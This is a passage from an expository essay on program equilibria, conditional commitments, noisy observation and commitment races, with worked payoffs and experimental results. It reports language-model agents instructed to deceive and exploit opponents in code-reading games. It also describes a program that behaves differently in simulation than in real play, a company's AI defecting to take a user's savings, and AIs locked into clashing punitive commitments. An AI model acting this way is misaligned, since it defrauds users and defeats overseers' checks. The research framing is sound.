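If both players submit this program, hers will usually run his, which will usually run hers, and so on. Each program in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating without running anything, so the chain eventually ends. The last program cooperates and each one above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate.

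The chance ε must be small enough that the other player still has a reason to cooperate. Suppose he submits a program that cooperates with probability q. Her program cooperates outright with probability ε, and with probability 1 − ε it copies a simulated move, which is cooperation with probability q. He expects

b[ε + (1 − ε)q] − cq = bε + q[b(1 − ε) − c].

He gains from a higher q only if the last bracket is positive, or in other words when

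ε < 1 − c/b.

In the running example, ε must be below 0.5. At 0.5 he is indifferent, and above it he should always defect. Oesterheld's 2022 note gives a limit of two thirds for a game in which the benefit is three times the cost, which agrees with this formula.

| ε | He expects by always defecting | He expects by always cooperating | Average simulations if both use the program |
|---|---|---|---|
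| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.67 |

She loses ε points on average to someone who always defects, so a smaller ε protects her better. But the average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, so a small ε requires a lot of computing. Oesterheld suggested in the AXRP interview that a program could first check whether its opponent is of the same kind and then skip the simulations, since their result would be obvious.

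The derivation assumes that the other program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. A program that could tell the two apart would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. The other program can't tell them apart here, because it receives the same input in both cases.

Oesterheld compares his program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and simulating the opponent corresponds to the later rounds. The program therefore achieves some of the effect of repeated play in a single game.

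Like FairBot, it cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld is not sure that this is a mistake. He imagines a player who picks his program at random from a list. Program 0 always cooperates. Program 1 cooperates only with programs that cooperate with program 0, program 2 only with those that cooperate with program 1, and so on. An opponent who defects against program 0 saves one point if she meets it but loses two if she meets program 1. If the list is endless and each program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before, she should cooperate with all of them when 2(1 − ε) > 1, which again means that ε must be below 0.5. A program that always cooperates may therefore be part of a conditional policy. This is plausible if a strategic player wrote the program, but much less plausible if she has met something that was never designed to respond to her.

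In his 2022 note, Oesterheld showed that FairBot, PrudentBot, the program with the simpler proof and his own program all cooperate with one another, though a program that requires an exact match cooperates with none of them. The easiest case is his program against the one with the simpler proof. His program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so one can prove that it will cooperate if the other does. The other program finds this proof and cooperates, and so his does too. PrudentBot needs a small change, because Oesterheld's program sometimes cooperates even with an unconditional defector. PrudentBot must accept a proof that its opponent defects against such a program with probability 1 − ε, instead of with certainty.

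This is a strong reason for two parties who write their policies separately to prefer any of the four to exact matching. They don't have to agree on a method, as long as each policy responds to what the other policy would do rather than how it is worded.

### Simulation with more than two players

Oesterheld's program may never finish running in larger groups. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, so each simulation would start 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is below one half, this average is more than one, and the simulations may multiply forever.

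Simulating one other player at random would stop this, but Cooper and colleagues give a game in which it fails. The players are Ann, Ben and Cleo. Ben and Cleo can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Ann can only move 3 points from Ben to Cleo, move 3 from Cleo to Ben, or do nothing. If Ben and Cleo both cooperate and Ann does nothing, everyone gets 6. If Ben alone defects, he gets 11, or 8 if Ann moves 3 of his points to Cleo. He is deterred only if Ann does this and Cleo also defects in response, which leaves him with 5. But if Ann simulates only Ben and sees him defect, she can't tell whether he was unprovoked or was punishing Cleo.

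Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many rounds into an imaginary repeated game they are. Each program simulates all the players in every earlier round and then responds to the whole history. The number of rounds is the same for everyone, so the simulations always end, and Ann can see who defected first.

With shared random numbers, such programs can support any achievable set of payoffs that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. Without them, Cooper and colleagues proved, no program based on simulation can support all the payoffs that exact matching can. Their version still covers more cases than Oesterheld's original. It works whenever each player's choice adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do, as in the game with Ann, Ben and Cleo.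 The running example also has this form, and with only two players, Oesterheld's program is enough for mutual cooperation.

### How much conditional commitments can support

A *folk theorem* describes the range of outcomes that can be stable in a type of game. Tennenholtz proved one for programs, and Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved one in 2010 for conditional commitments in general. Bastianello and Ismail explain that the 2010 model replaces programs with *commitment devices*, which condition on one another in a way that produces exactly one outcome.

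The theorem is that, with two players, conditional commitments can support any achievable pair of payoffs in which each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself if the other tried to minimize her payoff. The commitments are voluntary, so a player who would get less than this would do better not to commit.

In the running example, each player can guarantee at least zero by defecting. The theorem covers mutual cooperation, which gives both players more than that, but it also covers less equal arrangements. Suppose he commits to cooperate 60% of the time if she commits to cooperate always, and to defect if she commits to anything else. He expects 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 points and she expects 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. She would prefer an equal deal, but she would get at most zero by refusing, so she has no reason to refuse. He could lower his rate to 50%, which would leave her with zero.

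Mutual defection also remains stable, because a program that ignores its input and always defects is still a best reply to another such program. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs instead of actions. The ability to commit makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the parties still have to settle on one of the many stable arrangements.

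### Language models that read and write programs

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this field, mainly to prove theorems about them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether large language models could read and write such programs.

For the reading test, the researchers took 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict from the code alone whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. In one version of the test, they removed all comments and strategy names from the code, and in another they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

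| Model and method | Original code | Strategy names removed | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best model misjudged about 29 of the 239 programs with the strategy names removed, and about 38 with all names replaced, so it was evidently following the logic of the code and not just recognising famous strategies. Models did worse on programs that made random choices, which would include Oesterheld's. More recent models would probably score higher. But a conditional cooperator has to predict whether a program will cooperate with her, which is harder, because a program that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator may still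 defect against a conditional one. Accuracy figures also don't show how often a model mistakes a defector for a cooperator.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models read the other player's code and write a program that responds to it as well as possible. Each model then revised its program using its score and the results of automatic tests for errors. They report that this worked in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. The players' goals mostly align in such tasks, so the results show that a model can adapt to another player's code, but not that it would cooperate when it could score higher by defecting.

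Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's writing experiment did include that temptation. Two agents, both running the model Kimi K2, wrote programs to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They then read each other's code and rewrote their own, ten times in each of ten runs. Each program also received its opponent's current code while playing. The payoffs were 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to each other.

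Agents of all three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, which the other two types exploited only moderately. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against what they had seen in their opponent's earlier code, while the deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation. Another language model classified the programs and found that only 9.9% of those written after the first attempt showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

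The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of only deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first attempt and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents found that simple strategies similar to tit for tat worked well, and they dropped the parts of their programs that analysed code. They could do without this analysis because each program played ten rounds and could respond to its opponent's earlier moves. A single encounter has no earlier moves to respond to, so the experiment does not show whether these models would write commitments that work in that case.

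## Letting the other side see the commitment

A matching commitment works as intended only if each party can tell whether the other has made it. Either party may overlook a genuine commitment or accept a worthless one. The reading accuracy v is the probability that a party correctly tells whether the other is committed.

### How accurate the reading must be

Suppose both parties have made a matching commitment, and each cooperates only on reading the other as committed. Each receives help with probability v and gives it with probability v, so each expects

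v(b − c) − k.

A defector who meets a committed party gains only if she misreads him, so he expects

(1 − v)b.

Committing therefore pays when

v > (b + k) / (2b − c).

In the running example, v must exceed 0.667 if the commitment takes nothing to arrange, and 0.733 if k = 0.2.

| v | Committed party expects (k = 0.2) | Defector expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
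| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Reciprocity without commitment needed a prediction accuracy p above 0.75, so commitment hardly changes the required accuracy, and raises it once k exceeds 0.25. A commitment therefore helps mainly because v is easier to raise than p. If others could read a commitment only as accurately as the students in the experiments read strangers, which is about 0.6 when both errors are equally common, a defector would do twice as well as a committed party.

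These figures assume that everyone she meets is either committed or, in the defector's case, facing someone who is. If only a share m of people have committed, she also loses a point whenever she mistakes one of the others for a committed party. In the running example, v must then exceed

(1 + m + k) / (1 + 2m).

With k = 0.2, she needs an accuracy of 0.85 if 50% of the population is committed and 0.94 if 30% is. At 20%, even perfect accuracy only lets her break even.

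The two kinds of misreading don't do equal harm. Let h now be the probability that a reader recognises a genuine commitment and f the probability that she accepts a false one. If everyone else is committed, committing pays when

h(b − c) − k > fb,

which in the running example is h − k > 2f. Accepting a false commitment counts twice as much as missing a genuine one. A wary reader with h = 0.8 and f = 0.1 and a trusting one with h = 0.95 and f = 0.25 are both right 85% of the time on average. With k = 0.2 and wary readers, a committed party expects 0.6 and a defector 0.2. With trusting readers they expect 0.75 and 0.5, so everyone gets more but the reason to commit is weaker.

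Whether the two parties make their mistakes at the same time also matters. If each reads the other separately with v = 0.9, both cooperate 81% of the time, and only one cooperates 18% of the time. If they instead rely on a shared register that shows both commitments 90% of the time and neither otherwise, they always do the same thing, so neither ever helps without being helped in return. Their average payoff is the same in both cases.

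### Why a contract is easier to read than a mind

Someone deciding whether to cooperate can examine a contract her partner has already signed, but she can only predict a choice he has yet to make. She can reread the contract or show it to other people. If three readers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With five readers, it is right about 94% of the time. Asking five people to watch her partner's face would help less, because they would all see the same smile and might all draw the same wrong conclusion.

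A committed party also wants the other side to understand him correctly. He can keep the wording of his commitment short, make a copy public, and let the other side question whoever holds his deposit. An uncommitted partner who means to cooperate can do little to show it except say so, which a defector would also do.

Public commitments also avoid the problem with predictors who judge a person by her manner, which stays the same whatever she chooses. A signed contract exists only if she chooses to sign it, so she can be confident that her decision to commit will change what an accurate reader sees.

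A defector has an incentive to produce a fake commitment, or a genuine contract with a loophole. The reader has to check that the commitment exists, that its terms require the other party to cooperate with her, and that breaking it would leave him worse off. Suppose each check is right 90% of the time. If she insists on all three, she recognises a sound commitment 73% of the time and accepts one with a single flaw only 8% of the time. With k = 0.2, a committed party then expects 0.53 points and a defector 0.16. If she checks only that the contract exists, she accepts one with a loophole 90% of the time. Its author then expects 1.8 points, while an honest party expects 0.7.

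DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, suggest that computer systems could be much better than humans at showing others how they work internally. The best language model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's reading test scored well above 0.733, though on an easier question than the one a conditional cooperator has to answer.

### Bagwell's argument that slight noise is fatal

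Economists have mostly studied imperfectly observed commitments in games where a leader commits to an action and a follower responds. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) argues that the leader loses the whole advantage of moving first if the follower sees that action with even slight noise.

Huck and Müller (1998) tested this argument in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, using a game in which each player goes left or right. The table shows the payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first.

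| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader goes left** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader goes right** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The leader gets 1.60 more by going right whatever the follower does, just as a player in the prisoner's dilemma always gets more by defecting. The follower does best by matching the leader. If she can see his move, he should go left, because she will follow and he will get 4.80. If she can't, he will go right, she will expect this and do the same, and he will get only 3.20. Committing visibly is therefore worth 1.60 to him.

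Now suppose she receives a report of his move that is right 99% of the time.

1. If she is certain that he has gone left, she will treat any report of "right" as one of the rare errors and go left anyway.
2. He can then go right without affecting her choice, and collect 6.40.
3. She should therefore not have been certain that he had gone left.

The only remaining equilibrium in *pure strategies*, where neither player randomises, is for both to go right. This holds however small the noise is, because someone who is already certain can dismiss any contrary report as an error.

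van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. If the leader occasionally goes right, the follower has a reason to pay attention. Huck and Müller work out the probabilities for their game. With an error rate of ε, the leader goes left with probability 1 − ε. The follower goes left whenever the report says "left", and after a report of "right" she still goes left with probability

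(1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε).

With 10% noise, he goes right 10% of the time. A report of "right" is then equally likely to be true (0.1 × 0.9) or false (0.9 × 0.1). She expects 2.80 marks from either move, so she is willing to randomise. She goes left 37.5% of the time, which gives him an expected 4.60 whichever way he goes. He therefore keeps 1.40 of the 1.60 he would gain from perfect visibility. With 1% noise he expects about 4.78, so he loses very little.

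The pure equilibrium that Bagwell identified still exists, as does another mixed one that comes close to it when noise is small. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory for choosing among equilibria that selects the one near the visible-commitment outcome. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that with more players too, small noise leaves an equilibrium close to at least one of those that perfect observation would support, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether noise destroys commitment, because that depends on which equilibrium people play.

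### What people did with unreliable reports

Huck and Müller ran their game at Humboldt University in Berlin with 120 economics students. There were three versions, with 0%, 1% and 10% noise, and each had 20 leaders and 20 followers. Everyone played five rounds in the same role and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy versions, the leader put his written choice in an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn to determine whether the report on the outside would be true. The follower opened the envelope only after choosing. A further session with 10% noise had 11 leaders and lasted ten rounds.

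The table shows how many leaders went left, the move that gives up 1.60 in the hope that the follower will respond.

| Round | No noise (20 leaders) | 1% noise (20 leaders) | 10% noise (20 leaders) | 10% noise, longer session (11 leaders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 | 9 |

In the last five rounds of the longer session, the numbers were 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9. Two leaders made all the moves to the right in the final three rounds. They said they found moving right less risky because it protected them from the worst payoff.

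With experience, most leaders learned to go left, not right as in Bagwell's equilibrium. Leaders went left even more often with 1% noise than with none. Huck and Müller attribute this difference partly to boredom in the version without noise, where players understood the game after two rounds and some began to vary their choices for no obvious reason.

Followers mostly believed the reports. In the noisy games, they went right after a report of "left" in 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), compared with 10.4% among followers who knew for certain that the leader had gone left. Leaders seem to have discovered that followers believed the reports, and to have relied on it.

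The leaders' final choices are consistent with the mixed equilibrium, but there were too few reports of "right" to properly test its predictions for the followers. Followers who believed whatever they read would have produced much the same results, and either explanation is encouraging for someone relying on a commitment.

The first round is the best guide to a single encounter, and its results are less encouraging. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders went left, not significantly different from the 15 who did so without noise. With 10% noise, only 7 did, and the number recovered only as leaders gained experience with several partners. Two parties who will meet only once can't gain that experience, so they should try to make the commitment clear enough that both can ignore the remaining doubt.

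### Paying to look

A similar difficulty arises if observation is perfect but costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if nobody could observe him. A follower who is certain what the leader has done has no reason to bear the cost of checking. The leader knows that she won't look, so he has no reason to keep his commitment. The paper also shows that the value of commitment returns if players are not perfectly rational, as in quantal response equilibrium.

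Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, trace both problems to the assumption that the follower is completely certain about the leader before observing him. Commitment loses its value only under that assumption, because otherwise she can learn something by looking. They think such certainty is rare outside theory, since she will usually have some doubt about his preferences, beliefs or rationality. In one of their examples, the leader randomises, and a follower who sees his move earns 3.33 on average, while one who doesn't earns 2.67.

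Even a little doubt can give a follower reason to check the leader's move. Suppose a follower in Huck and Müller's game would go left without looking, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the leader has gone right. Looking would save her 1.60 marks if the leader has gone right, so it is worth up to 0.08 marks to her. Doubt about the other party therefore supports commitment here, although it weakens the case for reciprocity.

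*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to run the other's program and learn what it will do. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is deciding whether to let a company's AI system manage it. If the company has told the system to cooperate, they make $50,000 and split it evenly, but if it has told the system to defect, the company takes all $150,000. Without any way to check, Alice keeps her money at home.

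Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the system, which cannot detect that it is in a simulation or at least cannot react to this. In one equilibrium, the company defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts the system blindly. Simulating saves her a $100,000 loss in 7% of cases, so on average it saves her the $7,000 it costs. The company gets $25,000 by cooperating and the same on average by defecting, because it steals $150,000 the one time in six that Alice doesn't simulate. Alice gains $16,250 on average. There is also still an equilibrium in which she stays away and the company would probably have cheated her if she hadn't.

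The table applies the same calculation to other prices.

| Price of simulating | Company defects | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | $23,750 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | $16,250 |
| $14,000 | 14% | 5 times in 6 | $7,500 |

When simulation becomes cheaper, the company defects less often, but Alice doesn't simulate more often. Her rate has to be high enough to make the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the price she pays doesn't affect the company. She would stop paying for simulation if the company defected too rarely to justify the price, and a lower price lowers that threshold. If simulation cost more than $20,000, she would do better to stay at home.

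Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation benefits both sides in a broad class of games where distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle. In other games, simulation can benefit one side at the other's expense, or harm both if their cooperation depends on the simulated player's ability to keep something private.

### What carries over to mutual reciprocity

In all these games, the follower wants to respond as the leader hopes. Alice, for example, would rather invest with an honest company than stay at home. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who learns that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who simulates the other then does whatever is best for herself, so adding simulation to the running example would change nothing. Seeing the other player's commitment helps her only if she is bound to reward it, and he can rely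 on that reward only if he can see that she is bound.

Bagwell's argument also no longer applies when both responses are bound. In his game, the follower can ignore the report, and the leader cannot detect this before he moves. In a matching commitment, the rule "cooperate if I read you as committed" is part of what the other side reads. If one player replaced it with a rule that ignored her reading, the other would notice with probability v and defect. Expected payoffs therefore fall gradually as v falls, instead of collapsing as soon as there is any noise.

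The effort of checking is harder to avoid, because a player may be able to read his partner's contract without being able to tell whether she has read his. Suppose checking is perfectly accurate but takes 0.05 points. If everyone were committed, she would cooperate without checking, and defectors could then profit from players who don't check. Checking saves her one point each time she meets a defector, so it is worthwhile only if defectors make up at least 5% of the population.

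With k = 0.2 and exactly 5% defectors, a committed party expects 0.7 points whether she checks or not. A defector expects the same if about 63% of committed parties check. Cooperation continues, but some defectors remain, much as in Alice's dealings with the company. The parties can do better if the commitment itself visibly requires them to check. A program that always reads its input before choosing a move meets this condition, and any points lost by reading are added to k.

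### How little the other side needs to see

What each party reveals about her policy must change if she changes what she is going to do, but she doesn't have to reveal the whole policy. Duclaux and colleagues prove a version of this for programs that receive only partial information about each other. They show that if each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the other side but makes a different move, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

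Suppose one agent lets the other test his program on a list of inputs. If the real encounter isn't on the list, he could submit a program that passes every test and then defects. Cooperation fails even if only one agent can do this, because he will defect and the other will then have no reason to cooperate.

If such substitutions are detectable at all, very little information may be enough. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and several colleagues consider policies that receive only one number, which measures how different the two policies are and may include random error. They suggest that a mediator might supply the number, or that the parties might see that the same code base produced both policies.

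In the simplest model, each party chooses a threshold and cooperates if the difference it perceives is no greater than that threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a separate error for each party, equally likely to be anywhere from zero to one. If both choose a threshold of one, neither perceives a difference greater than one, so they always cooperate.

Suppose she tries to defect a little more by lowering her threshold to 0.9. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, which has two effects:

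- She perceives a difference above 0.9 in 20% of cases, so she defects in those cases and saves 0.2 points.
- He perceives a difference above one in 10% of cases, so he defects in those cases and she loses 0.2 points of benefit.

In the running example, she breaks even because his cooperation falls half as fast as hers and help is worth twice its cost. If help were worth three times its cost, she would lose 0.3 points to save 0.2. This is the same requirement as an R of one half, but the link now comes from a measurement that responds to her policy instead of a prediction of her choice.

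How errors are distributed matters more than how large they are. If errors are spread evenly over a wider range, the parties can still cooperate fully, because both can raise their thresholds to match. But if errors follow a bell curve, the thresholds in the running example can be no higher than the most common error, so the parties cooperate at most half the time.

Oesterheld and his colleagues also prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, a single number for how much the players' policies differ can support every cooperative outcome that full access to each other's code can support. The number needs only two possible values. More natural measures support far fewer outcomes. In symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, and under some conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, because a player who was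 getting less could copy the other's policy and make the two as similar as possible.

They then tested whether neural networks could learn such policies. They built a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating and defecting were both complicated functions that a network had to learn. Helping gave the other player five times what the helper lost, and each player scored −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both defected. The two networks took turns adjusting to do as well as possible against each other.

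| Training | Runs | Result | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random starting points | 26 | generally mutual defection | −5.26 |
| After pretraining | 28 | partial cooperation in 26 runs | about −2.77 |

Pretraining taught each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents, which gave it a rough version of the policy "cooperate with those like me". Without pretraining, a network that tried cooperating would have met an opponent that didn't respond to similarity, so nothing would have reinforced the cooperation. Even with pretraining, the networks cooperated almost fully at first and then partly unlearned it. The experiment shows that networks can learn these policies with some help, at a ratio much more favourable than two. An opponent trained to look similar while defecting would be a harder test than the random ones used in pretraining.

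Duclaux and colleagues varied the amount of information more directly. They gave each of eight programs a belief about which of the eight it was facing. Transparency was the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed, so zero meant it revealed nothing and one meant it identified the opponent. A program cooperated if it assigned enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with. They called the required probability the program's caution. Help gave the recipient three times what the helper lost by giving it.

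| Caution | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5, signals based on how programs behave | 0.14 |
| 0.5, signals based on how their code looks | 0.07 |
| 0.8, signals based on how programs behave | 0.48 |
| 1, either kind of signal | 1 |

At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which more successful programs spread reached it. Below this threshold, populations nearly always settled on mutual defection, although in a few narrow ranges they cycled without settling.

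These numbers don't translate into values of v. They also depend on the eight programs used. All the programs in a simulation had the same caution, which may help explain the sudden change. Some matches also depended on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, and the researchers assumed one answer. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. The general pattern seems more reliable. A party who demands certainty before cooperating needs complete transparency, while one who will act on a fair probability can manage with much less but risks being exploited by a defector.

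### Showing the policy without giving away secrets

A party may want others to read her commitment but have good reason to hide other facts about herself. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first offers to divide it, and if the second refuses, they fight. The second country knows whether its army is strong or weak, but the first does not. If the first thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country would refuse. If the second country is in fact strong, they fight a war that harms both.

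Inspectors could reveal the army's true strength. Economists have found that parties who can prove such facts often end up revealing everything. The strong prove their strength, others take silence as a sign of weakness, and those in the middle then want to prove they are not the weakest. But here the inspectors would also learn which of two places is the army's weak point. The first country won't risk a surprise attack while it has to guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Once it knew the location, it would attack. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, even if its army is strong and the secrecy leads to war.

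DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional as well. The second country commits to admit inspectors only if the first has committed to divide the territory according to what the inspectors find and not to attack the weak point. If the first has made any other commitment, the second reveals nothing and falls back on a punishment policy. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such commitments, players can support any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least what she could expect if the others punished her while withholding their own information. This includes every outcome that could not be improved for one player without harming another. Earlier models without verifiable disclosure also had to ensure that nobody gained by lying about private information, which is unnecessary here because players can withhold information but cannot falsify it.

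The same approach could help a party in the running example. Suppose her internal records contain something that an uncommitted partner could use to make her lose 1.5 points, and that half the people she meets are committed. If she opened the records to everyone and cooperated only with committed partners, she would expect to lose 0.25 points before counting k. If she opened them only to committed partners, she would expect to gain 0.5. She can do this only if the commitment can be read without the records, so she should keep its terms public and store the sensitive facts separately.

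The commitments in DiGiovanni and Clifton's proof recognise each other by exact identity, so they are as brittle as programs that compare text. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a version for computer programs, based on Oesterheld's program that sometimes cooperates without simulating its opponent. This version produces approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating. They present their results as an upper limit on what highly transparent agents could achieve, and they assume that each player reads the others' commitments without error. A player who could misread another's commitment would need to be warier than if she were risking only her help, because an impostor would also obtain her secrets.

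## Agreeing on terms when commitments can clash

"Cooperation for cooperation" describes only one bargain when each party must either help fully or refuse. Most exchanges also allow partial help, so the phrase can describe many bargains. Suppose each party can give any fraction of the benefit and loses a proportional amount by giving it. If A gives a fraction α and B gives a fraction β, A gets 2β − α and B gets 2α − β.

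| A gives | B gives | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 100% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 100% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.2 | 1.4 |

All four bargains are better for both parties than mutual defection, and none can be improved for one party without harming the other. By the folk theorem for conditional commitments, each can be stable. But if A and B each commit to give 60% only if the other gives everything, and to defect otherwise, no exchange satisfies both commitments, so both defect and get nothing.

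A therefore has to predict which terms B will accept. Suppose he is certain to accept an equal exchange and accepts her 60% terms with probability y. She should insist on those terms only if 1.4y > 1, which means y must exceed about 0.71. For the milder 80% terms, y must exceed about 0.83, because she gains less if he accepts. Commitment lets her verify what B has already bound himself to, but if he is still deciding, his answer may be as hard to predict as his choice to cooperate was.

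Reading commitments accurately doesn't help if both parties choose before either has read the other's commitment. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's.

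### The race to commit first

Suppose each party can be firm or flexible. A firm party insists on receiving everything while giving 60%, and a flexible party accepts either those terms or an equal exchange. The table shows A's payoff first.

| | B is firm | B is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A is firm** | 0, 0 | 1.4, 0.2 |
| **A is flexible** | 0.2, 1.4 | 1, 1 |

This is a version of *Chicken*, a game named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If A visibly binds herself to be firm before B decides, he does best to be flexible and she gets 1.4. If he binds himself first, she gets 0.2. That difference of 1.2 points is more than either party gains from an equal exchange.

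In *The Commitment Races problem*, AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) calls the resulting contest a commitment race. He is concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves.

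"First" here refers to how little an agent has learned about the other when it commits, not to clock time. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace and yields to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, so it can gain by binding itself before it learns very much. If both agents do this, their commitments can clash, as when two drivers in a game of chicken throw their steering wheels out of the window at the same moment.

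This can happen even if neither is reckless. If A thinks B is flexible with probability q, she expects 1.4q from being firm and q + 0.2(1 − q) from being flexible, so being firm is better for her whenever q is above one third. At q = 0.4, for example, she expects 0.56 from being firm and 0.52 from being flexible. If B thinks the same about her, both are firm and both get nothing.

Agents who care about fairness can also clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other defines it as demanding more than the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the two systems meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

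In the running example, both solutions recommend an equal exchange, because the parties are in identical positions. They recommend different exchanges if A's help is worth three points to B while B's help is still worth two to A. B gives everything under each of the rules below.

| Rule | A gives | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash (here, both give everything) | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 89% | 1.11 | 1.67 |
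| Equal gains | 75% | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If A refuses anything below her Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B refuses anything below his Nash share, they disagree about a ninth of A's contribution and lose the whole exchange. They lose more if their commitments also require them to punish each other. If the punishment leaves each with a payoff of −3, both would have been better off had neither been able to commit.

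One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that the agents would be better off as a group if they thought longer, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may bind themselves before they are as wise as they could be. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people can rarely make drastic commitments at will, whereas a software agent can alter its own code, and that some such agents may have little to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He is not certain that the problem is big.

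### Whether updateless agents escape

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that updateless agents can still have reason to hurry to commit, even though they already act as if they had committed in advance. He starts with a bet on a fair coin. On heads, someone asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing back. On tails, the same person pays the agent $1,000, provided that it would have handed over the $100 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, when an ordinary agent would rather keep its money.

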